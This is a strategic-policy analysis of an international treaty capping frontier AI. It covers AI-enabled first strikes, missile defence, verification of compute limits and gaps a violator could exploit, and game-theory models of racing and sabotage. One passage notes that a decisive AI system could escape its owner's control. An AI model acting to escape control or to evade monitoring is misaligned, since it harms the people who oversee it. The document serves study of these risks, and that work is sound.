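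If an attacker relies on one sensor network and one set of software, its strikes on different launchers will tend to succeed or fail together, because whatever defeats the system in one place probably defeats it everywhere. This raises the chance of complete success, but also the chance of a disaster in which most of the launchers survive. However, the first explosions warn the remaining crews, who may scatter or fire, so success against some launchers reduces the chance of success against the rest. Nobody could find out beforehand which case applied, because a state cannot rehearse a disarming strike on the real target.

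A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows what such odds mean for a decision to attack. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, V the value of disarming the rival and D the cost of a nuclear war if the strike fails. Leaving out the attacker's other costs, a strike is worthwhile only if

V > D(1 − π)/π.

With π at 0.6 per cent, the benefit of disarming the rival would have to be about 168 times as great as the harm from the nuclear war. If π were 95 per cent, the benefit would have to be only about a twentieth as great as the harm.

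The formula treats one surviving missile as equal to a hundred, and strategists disagree about whether it should. Most academic theorists think that if even a tenth of Russian or Chinese weapons got through, the devastation would make talk of victory meaningless. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, optimists often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal will deter. American governments have long preferred a policy called damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An official who holds that view might see real value in a strike that would almost certainly leave a few launchers intact, so the lower boundary of level 4 is unclear.

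#### Missile defence

The stronger a state's missile defence, the less complete its first strike has to be. Suppose each surviving launcher in the example fires one warhead and the attacker intercepts 90 per cent of the warheads. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to about 61 per cent. Combining a first strike with missile defence is a better argument for a possible level 4 advantage than any claim about perfect tracking, although the attacker would still face a 39 per cent chance of at least one nuclear explosion at home.

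No country is close to intercepting 90 per cent of a large attack. Within half an hour, the defence has to tell real warheads from decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help the defence recognise decoys, but the rival can mislead this software too, by falsifying its missile tests.

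Attackers have so far had the cost advantage over missile defences. In one of Pimpale's illustrations, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. But the rival could still avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Fearon pointed out that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance.

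#### Command systems

Winter-Levy considered cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command and the hardest to assess. A model that finds flaws in well-guarded networks might delay a launch order or blind the satellites that warn of an attack. But the American command system has more than 150 components, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Fearon would also isolate the most important computers from outside networks more rigorously than states do now.

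Even a successful attack on command systems would probably only give the attacker time to destroy the weapons themselves. British submarines carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to retaliate if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Decades of science in a few years

These countermeasures assume that the defender has time to adopt them, which those who expect AI to become decisive doubt. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) considered a world in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and detection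 would be fifty years ahead of what the Navy had expected at the end of that submarine's life. They offered this as an illustration and noted that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering, testing and paperwork behind satellites and missiles. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and the direct cost of what they sell 31 to 51 per cent.

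Those shares support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicted. If AI made research and administration free, total spending would fall only by a factor of two to three, because the direct costs would remain. To reach a factor of ten, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argued that many components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But welding, launch operations and raw materials would also have to become much cheaper, and he did not assume any progress in robotics.

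Some writing on the AI race assumes a decisive result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its nuclear formula with a race to AGI in which the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike. The model's conclusion depends on that assumption, so the model cannot be used as evidence that the advantage would be decisive.

### No single threshold

The opposing view is that AI improves gradually and unevenly, and that armies absorb it slowly. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gave the example of an AI finding a brilliant way to use drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and training, often against opposition within their own organisation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that armed forces and economies would then need more than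 a few years to integrate it widely. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation, whatever the technology can do.

Having to build hardware also gives a rival warning, because it can see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and start building more missiles. Winter-Levy identified an important exception. If a state already owns the sensors and a new model suddenly gets far more out of their data, outsiders may not notice. A secret model above the treaty's cap would deliver this kind of gain. Meanwhile, commercial demand is filling orbit with satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, countries launched more than 2,800 in 2023, compared with about 100 a year in the 2000s.

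The slow view is therefore more convincing for missile defence and underwater drones than for intelligence analysis. It also holds for intelligence analysis if the missing information was never in the data, but a government could not be sure that this was true of its rival's data. Fetter and Sankaran also pointed out that the same technologies can protect nuclear forces, for instance by allowing large constellations to replace a few vulnerable warning satellites. The effect on the balance then depends on which side adapts faster.

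### How large the American lead is

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, according to public estimates. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of roughly three to six months when it released its V4 model, while the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months. These figures date from the first half of 2026 and compare openly released Chinese models with the best American commercial ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the site that China also has models it does not publish, so the real gap may be smaller or larger.

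If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as in the British cyber tests, a three-month lead means a model can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long, and a seven-month lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long. This estimate assumes that Chinese models are following the same path with a delay, and it doesn't apply to fields where progress is slower.

The Cipher Brief went too far in calling the lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms on the grounds that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. If both armies needed five years to adopt a new model, the one that received it seven months earlier would also finish seven months earlier. The lead loses its value if the army that has it takes over seven months longer than its rival to adopt the model. For example, an army that takes six years would have the model in service five months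 after a rival that takes five. The Pentagon was still connecting Maven to the rest of its forces after nine years, so differences of a year or more seem likely.

A treaty would change this comparison. If one side kept to the limits and the other secretly kept developing AI beyond them, the gap between their models would grow for as long as the violation stayed hidden, and could eventually exceed any plausible difference in adoption speed. A violator's lead therefore might not stay as small as today's.

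### Why belief matters as much as fact

Jervis's point that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel also applies to AI. Mueller argued that the stability of the AI race depends more on leaders' expectations than on what the technology can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly warns that rumours alone can make a state fear its rival's project.

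Uncertainty that deters an attacker does little to reassure the target. Lalwani asked her listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would probably doubt it, and would need very high confidence to order a strike. A Chinese leader would need only to suspect that the system might work before starting to build more launchers. A one in twenty chance that the United States would reach level 4 within ten years might be intolerable to Chinese officials but too low for American officials to plan a war around.

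Fear of this kind can weaken a treaty even if no state intends to strike first. Pimpale expects nuclear powers that lose confidence in their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), nuclear powers would then have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A state might also break the cap by training a forbidden model to learn what its rival's model could find, or to design better ways to hide its nuclear forces. Decoys and extra submarines would address the same fear more directly and within the treaty's limits, but they would not reassure a government that fears an unforeseeable breakthrough.

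Pruet and colleagues observed that a nation's belief that it has time to respond is itself stabilising. Claims that the winner of the AI race will win everything are destabilising, which is why Lalwani recommended that officials choose their words about racing carefully. Trump's September post did not follow this advice.

### Where today's evidence falls

Only the extra gain from a model above the cap counts here, so the help that existing AI gave American forces against Iran does not. On present evidence, the extra gain is at level 1 in intelligence, logistics and autonomous weapons. In autonomous weapons, it could reach level 2 if a model discovered tactics that a rival was slow to copy.

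Cyber operations come closest to level 2 because the British tests found large differences between models, but no public case shows a better model deciding a battle between capable armies. Cyber operations are also the most plausible route to level 3. Fearon thought that a state able to expel every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's command and sensors could gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a time, though he did not know whether that was realistic.

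No public evidence suggests that any state is near level 4. The submarines are still hard to find, missile defence would fail against a large attack, and the cheapest countermeasures do not depend on having good AI. Pruet and colleagues, who take the possibility of rapid change seriously, judged in February 2026 that the output of AI models was not yet changing the foundations of national power. This assessment is fairly reliable for the next few years, because new sensors and interceptors take that long to build. It is much less reliable for the mid-2030s, particularly if one side's models improve for several years while the other side's do not.

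## Judging whether a violation would be caught and answered in time

A violator's lead can grow for as long as its secret programme continues, so the danger depends on how soon the compliant state detects the violation and what it can then do. Judging this requires separate estimates of the chance of detection, the delay before detection, the time the compliant state needs to respond, and the chance that its response restores its position.

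The compliant state must detect a violation and respond to it within the response window, which runs from the start of the violation until that state can no longer recover. Suppose the window is 24 months and a response takes nine. The state must then detect the violation within 15 months. If it has a 5 per cent chance of doing so each month, its chance of detection is 71 per cent over 24 months but only 54 per cent over the first 15. If its response works four times in five, its chance of recovering in time is 43 per cent.

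| Change to the example | Detects in time | Recovers in time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54% | 43% |
| Monthly chance of detection rises from 5% to 10% | 79% | 64% |
| Response takes 3 months instead of 9 | 66% | 53% |
| Response always works | 54% | 54% |
| Window lasts 36 months instead of 24 | 75% | 60% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the detection rate alone can mislead. A state that detects most violations may still detect many of them too late. Whether a 43 per cent chance of failure would deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

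The time a rival has to respond also depends on the kind of gain. A violator could use a secret model for cyber operations as soon as training ended, so its rival might have only months to protect particular secrets. The rival would rarely lose its position if those secrets were stolen. A threat to nuclear forces would usually take years to build, unless the violator already owned the sensors and needed only a better model.

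### What verification can observe

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check another's large-scale use of compute, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The paper has not yet had formal peer review. In its scheme, a state declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. The verifier then checks that the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters of chips exist.

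They identified six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it observes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems; the verifier may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
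| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with declared work | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Results depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, signals and computer networks | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

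Satellite images and public records can supplement these layers, but Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

Adding layers helps only where they can detect the same kind of violation. If three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they have an 88 per cent chance. But if only one layer can reveal an undeclared data centre, a state that builds one faces a 50 per cent chance of exposure, however well inspectors monitor the declared sites. A rational violator would choose the kind of violation least likely to be exposed, so the chance of detecting that kind roughly determines the detection rate of the whole system.

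Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly judged, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research and development. One of the faster options is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

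Physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart favoured tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and the supply chain is easier to monitor. They doubted that power readings and similar measurements alone could show what a chip was doing. They preferred to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently across the groups.

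These methods suit the working example's cap on compute much better than its pause in capability research. A few researchers can test an idea on far fewer chips than Baker and colleagues' definition covers, and a small team has few potential whistleblowers. This weakness matters most for cyber operations, where a little extra training may produce a stronger attacker. Even the cap would become harder to enforce as chips and training methods improved, and Baker and colleagues doubt any fixed limit could hold indefinitely.

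### From a warning to a finding

An alarm seldom proves a violation. Suppose inspectors test 200 data centres a year, using a test that catches 80 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant centres. If the chance that one of the centres is in violation is 5 per cent each year, the inspectors can expect about four false alarms a year and one real alarm every 25 years. Any alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

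If two more independent tests with the same error rates are also positive, the chance that the violation is real rises to 94 per cent. But each test takes time, and all three would be positive for only about half of real violations. Inspectors who insist on near certainty will therefore leave less time to respond and miss more cheating.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome steps for ambiguous cases. The verifier could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause at the data centre, or impose a partial penalty. A pause is especially useful because it stops any forbidden training there while the inquiry continues. If the state refuses to cooperate, the verifier can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

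The compliant state also has to decide whether the other government is responsible for a violation, since a company might break the rules without official approval. Baker and colleagues propose requiring host governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity.

Political hesitation can add further delay. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If so, better sensors would speed up detection but not the response.

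### Why security makes inspection harder

Inspectors looking for a treaty violation may learn other things that help their own armed forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others of its compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which describes a seminar by Vaynman, adds that monitoring data can reveal other capabilities or targets.

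A careless inspection of a commercial data centre could expose a company's model, training data and code. At a military one, such as the secure centres the Pentagon wants to build under AI Arsenal, it could also show which targeting systems the air force runs, how much computing they need and where an enemy should strike to disable them. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states might tolerate disclosing the locations of military data centres, but they would find it much harder to accept disclosing what runs inside them.

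The other obstacle is AI's civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, examines how the mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. They later applied their theory to AI in Kreps and colleagues, describing a "dead zone" for agreements. A technology falls into it when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the wider economy. Nuclear power is easier to control because it occupies a narrow niche, so inspectors at a power plant learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

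The working example avoids part of this problem. Its cap applies to every frontier training run, whether the model is for a bank or an air force, so an inspector has to establish the size of the run but not its purpose. But data centres are spread widely through the economy, so to show that nobody is exceeding the cap, a state may have to admit inspectors to sites that serve hospitals, banks, laboratories and intelligence agencies.

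Vaynman and Volpe think that effective checks on frontier models would probably require a state to reveal its algorithms, its training data and how it uses the models. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose examining confidential material on a computer that both sides have secured, which would release little more than a pass or fail result. Britain's AISI has already used an early version of the necessary chip technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But those tests were between a government and a willing company, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can secure such a system against a rival's intelligence services.

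Vaynman and Volpe also expect major AI advances to remain fairly visible, because companies want publicity and customers. That expectation is less reliable under a treaty, since a company that had trained a forbidden model could hardly advertise it.

### Whether the closed state would cheat while the open one complied

Some critics argue that a treaty would bind only the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote that China intends to cheat. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Their evidence is mainly China's record on trade agreements and violations by earlier closed states. That evidence is relevant to whether China would want to cheat, but a treaty's safety also depends on whether outsiders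 would notice the cheating.

Satellites can photograph construction sites and power stations in both the United States and China. The greatest difference is that American journalists, courts, legislators and former employees can expose a secret programme in ways that would be much riskier in China. Baker and colleagues recognise that whistleblower programmes need to protect staff from state suppression, and such programmes are less likely to succeed where that protection is weak.

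But China is not completely opaque. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of AI servers. They use these cases to prove that people get around export controls, but the cases also show that outsiders can detect some of this. They say Claude largely wrote the part of their article with these examples, so the original reports are better evidence.

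American openness has limits too. Public information about commercial laboratories would reveal little about a classified data centre, and a law that binds companies might not stop a president from approving a secret military programme. A fair comparison would have to include classified sites in both countries.

In the earlier example, suppose outsiders have a 10 per cent chance each month of detecting a violation in the open state and a 3 per cent chance in the closed one. Over 15 months, they would have a 79 per cent chance of catching the open state and a 37 per cent chance of catching the closed one. The critics would then be right that the treaty was unequal. However, the United States would have more reason to fear undetected Chinese cheating than China would have to fear undetected American cheating, so the open state could have the stronger defensive motive to break the treaty. No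 public study appears to have measured the real detection rates.

Dodge and Hochberg would restrict China's access to chips instead of seeking an agreement. Their examples suggest this policy would also depend on detecting what Chinese organisations buy and use.

### What the compliant state could do

The compliant state's most obvious response is to restart its own frontier programme. It could do so quickly if it had kept its researchers together and could divert chips from permitted work. Training would still take months, as frontier development usually does.

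Restarting stops the lead from growing but does not close it. If a violation goes undetected for nine months and the restart takes another nine, the violator is 18 months ahead, and it stays that far ahead if both states then progress at the same speed. At the pace AISI measured in its cyber tests, an 18-month lead would let the violator's models complete tasks about 14 times as long as those the compliant state's models could. A secret programme would probably progress more slowly, but to catch up, the compliant state would still need to advance faster than the violator, copy its methods or slow it down.

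Sanctions and export controls could slow a violating state if it depended on foreign chips, equipment or customers. Baker and colleagues also list the withdrawal of security guarantees and of shared AI benefits. These penalties may deter a violation, but they do not take away a model the state has already trained. A state that expected its lead to make it militarily safe might accept several years of lost trade.

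### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a faster response called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The Center for AI Safety compares the idea to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. A government that expected sabotage might see no point in starting.

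Unlike restarting, sabotage can reduce the violator's lead directly. In the example above, it would have to set the violator back 18 months to restore parity, and a six-month setback would still leave a 12-month lead. The sabotage would also have to happen before training ended, since damaging the chips afterward would not remove the finished model.

Deterrence also requires a credible threat, and Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, gave several reasons to doubt this one. States may find it hard to measure a rival's progress precisely. A state that expects to lose the race might accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. An attacker that hopes to remain anonymous has less to fear from retaliation. A treaty could provide a clearer trigger than "an aggressive bid", but Mueller warned that a rival can safely approach an explicit red line.

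The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Nuclear powers are vulnerable largely because physics makes missile defence difficult, but a state might have to leave its AI industry open to attack on purpose to make sabotage a dependable threat. Mueller thought this would be hard for the United States, where many private companies own the data centres and much of the system has backups.

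*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluated the proposal and its implications for AI policy. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers an alternative, recommending mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack. The risk of sabotage could also make a treaty harder to verify. Knowing a data centre's location and layout would help an inspector confirm compliance, but it would also help a saboteur, so a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

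### Preventive attack

A government might go further and use missiles or aircraft to stop a rival before the rival gained a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a serious risk, particularly if the leading state cannot convince others that it would not use AI to dominate them. A state that feared domination might prefer to fight while it still had a chance.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about the probability of preventive attacks,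 which can include strikes short of war.

This suggests that the compliant state might face more danger after a successful violation than the violator faced while carrying it out, because the violator, once ahead, might strike to stop the other state from catching up. Both papers concern AGI, however. Today's models seem likely to bring smaller gains, which would give a state much less reason to take such a risk.

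Mueller also found reasons for restraint. Disabling the large American AI industry would take more than a few limited strikes, and a major attack on either country could lead to nuclear war. China might prefer to let the United States make the first breakthrough and then adopt it more effectively. Covert attacks are harder to deter, but those small enough to conceal may do little damage.

A state can instead try to lengthen the response window before any violation occurs. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. This strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. In the example at the start, extending the window from 24 to 36 months raised the chance of timely recovery from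 43 to 60 per cent without improving detection. Most such defences would also pose little threat to a rival. But backups and extra security cost money, and Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they are convinced of the need.

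## Calculating whether breaking the treaty pays

A state deciding whether to break the treaty has to compare four outcomes: both sides comply, it cheats alone, its rival cheats alone, or both cheat. If it can put a value on each and estimate the odds of detection, it can work out which choice should serve it better. Nobody knows the true values, but rough estimates can still show whether ambition or fear would drive a violation, and how much inspection it would take to deter one.

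### RAND's model of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduced the problem to four numbers. In their model, two countries are trying to develop AGI, and exactly one will get there first. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to proceed cautiously or to race by cutting back on safety work. In the working example, caution means keeping to the treaty's limits and racing means breaking them.

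Coming first is worth A. Coming second is worth B, because the loser can still adopt the technology later. If both countries race or both are cautious, each has an equal chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which covers dangers such as losing control of AGI, its use to build weapons of mass destruction, and instability that leads to war between great powers.

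Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 2. These invented values give a state the following payoffs.

| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0.5A + 0.5B = 6 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 2.4 |
| State races | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 5.6 | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 4 |

Racing raises a state's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points whatever its rival does, from 50 to 70 per cent against a compliant rival and from 30 to 50 per cent against a racing one. First place is worth 8 more than second. The gain from racing, before counting the danger, is therefore

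g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

How much danger racing adds depends on whether the rival complies with the treaty. If the rival complies, racing creates a harm of 2 that would not otherwise occur. This outweighs the gain of 1.6, so the state ends up 0.4 worse off. If the rival is already racing, the state will suffer that harm anyway, so racing leaves it 1.6 better off.

Because g is smaller than c, this is a coordination game. Each state prefers to comply if the other complies and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If c falls to 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone then gives a state 6.6, compared with 6 for mutual compliance. If the other state races, racing gives it 5, compared with 3.4 for complying. Each state therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 5 instead of the 6 they would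 get if both complied.

The military estimates enter this calculation through A − B. The military part of that difference is small if a forbidden AI model would only speed up some staff work, but the difference is enormous if the AI would let the winner impose terms on a nuclear power. The calculation also assumes that somebody always develops AGI, even when both countries are cautious. This assumption fits a treaty badly, because a cap that held might prevent anyone from developing AGI for years.

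Under a treaty, each side also has to choose repeatedly between restraint and racing. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries make this choice in every round until AGI arrives, and collect some return from ordinary progress in the meantime. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side threatens to race permanently once the other has raced.

In one example, c is 1 and AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round. A country gets 1 for each round without AGI, or 1.5 if it races alone. Permanent restraint is worth 10 in total, while racing once and then facing a permanent race is worth 9.72. If the chance of AGI arriving is 50 per cent a round, racing is worth slightly more than restraint, 7.05 against 7, because the threat of retaliation has less force when the game may end before anyone can carry it out.

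### How much suspicion restraint can survive

In the coordination game, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be racing. The RAND report doesn't calculate how much suspicion is too much, but its payoffs imply an answer. Let q be the probability the state gives to its rival racing. Racing always brings the gain g, and it adds the cost c only if the rival is complying, which has probability 1 − q. Compliance is therefore the better choice as long as

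g < (1 − q)c, or q < 1 − g/c.

With g at 1.6 and c at 2, the threshold is 20 per cent. A state that puts the chance at 10 per cent should comply. One that puts it at 30 per cent should race, because racing has an expected value of 5.12 and complying has 4.92.

The state commits that violation only out of fear, since it gains nothing by racing against a compliant rival and would rather both sides comply. Its rival may feel the same, and may also race if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the first state's suspicion has passed the threshold. Two governments that both want the treaty to hold could therefore break it.

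An inconclusive inspection could cause this. In the earlier example of 200 data centres and three tests, two positive results would put the chance of a real violation at about 29 per cent. A government with a 20 per cent threshold would then have reason to start racing before the third test, even though its rival was probably innocent. A temporary pause at the suspect site would let the government wait for the third result.

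The threshold depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might create more risk than one. If the second racer reduced both sides' payoffs by a further 1, the threshold in the example would double to 40 per cent. If it reduced them by more than 1.6, a state would do better to comply even if it were certain that its rival was racing.

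### Adding the odds of detection

RAND's single-round game has no inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds them to a model of a treaty that pauses frontier AI. In that model, a country that secretly advances gets away with it unless the other side finds out within the response window and restarts its own programme.

Gan's example has these payoffs for each country:

| Outcome | Payoff |
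|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Breakout that the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| Contested race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs come from assumptions about what a government values. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the countries share equally unless only one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if both do. Breaking out lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. An unanswered breakout is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

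Without inspection this is a prisoner's dilemma, since 3.2 exceeds 2.5 and 1.0 exceeds 0.6. With inspection, a breakout becomes a gamble. If d is the chance that the rival detects it in time, the violator expects 3.2(1 − d) + 1.0d. That falls to the value of compliance when

d = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Detection can therefore deter a violation even if it fails more often than it works, because a violator loses much more if caught than it gains if it succeeds. But with a 32 per cent chance of detection, a state that breaks the treaty anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A government worried about a rival that is reckless, or that values control more than assumed here, would want a much higher chance of detection.

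In Gan's example, with a response window of 12 months, enough monitoring for a 32 per cent chance of stopping a breakout costs each country 0.86. Each gains only 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a contested race, so neither would spend more than that on monitoring. Even at that limit, 51 per cent of breakouts would succeed. Cutting that figure to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2.

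In the previous section's first example, the compliant state had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a violation and recovering in time. Under the payoffs here, that would be enough to deter a violation. In the example of two unequal rivals, if a response works four times in five, outsiders would detect a violation and respond successfully about 63 per cent of the time for the open state and about 29 per cent for the closed state. The same treaty would therefore deter the open state but not the closed one.

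Even the 32 per cent figure assumes that the state fully trusts its rival. If the rival is racing, a state that violates the treaty gets 1.0, while a state that complies gets 1.0 if it notices the racing in time and 0.6 if it does not. The thresholds below combine these payoffs with the earlier reasoning about suspicion and are not part of Gan's results.

| Chance of timely detection | Expected value of cheating on a compliant rival | Suspicion at which complying stops paying |
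|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.50 | 0% |
| 35% | 2.43 | 21% |
| 40% | 2.32 | 43% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 67% |

If the chance of detection is only just high enough to remove the gain from cheating, any doubt about the rival tips a state towards cheating. Raising that chance by eight percentage points lets a state keep complying despite a good deal of distrust. Better inspection makes cheating less attractive and also protects a compliant state against a rival that cheats.

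Deterrence also requires the compliant state to want to restart after it finds a violation. In the example it does, because a contested race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race. If the chance were above about 53 per cent, waiting would be the better choice, and a violator that understood this would have little to fear from detection. In the paper's own scenario of AI development, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Gan reports that with the risks from that scenario, waiting is better at the start of the pause, which means no amount of monitoring deters a violation at that point.

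Danger from a second racer therefore makes a frightened state less likely to race, but it also makes a state's threat to respond to cheating less believable.

### Whether the danger makes restraint rational

Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is over which of the two games governments are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that governments are playing a coordination game, which the paper calls a "trust dilemma."

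Those reasons rest on two assumptions. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accepted both for the sake of argument and drew three consequences:

- Rivals would see an ASI project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded.
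- A system able to defeat any army would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that.
- The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If the dangers are that large, a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman also observed that a state needs less trust as the difference in payoff between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. The same is true in the RAND model, where that difference is c. When the difference is large, verification could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

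Their own example shows how a state might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI it built, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States holds back. If it regards Chinese control and loss of control as equally disastrous, it will build the ASI, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than 20. If verification under a treaty brought the chance of China secretly building an ASI below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

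The argument applies only to AI that would be decisive. A government that broke the cap to find more flaws in a rival's software would not expect to dominate the world, and it might see little danger in doing so. For such a violation, g is small, but c may be even smaller, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

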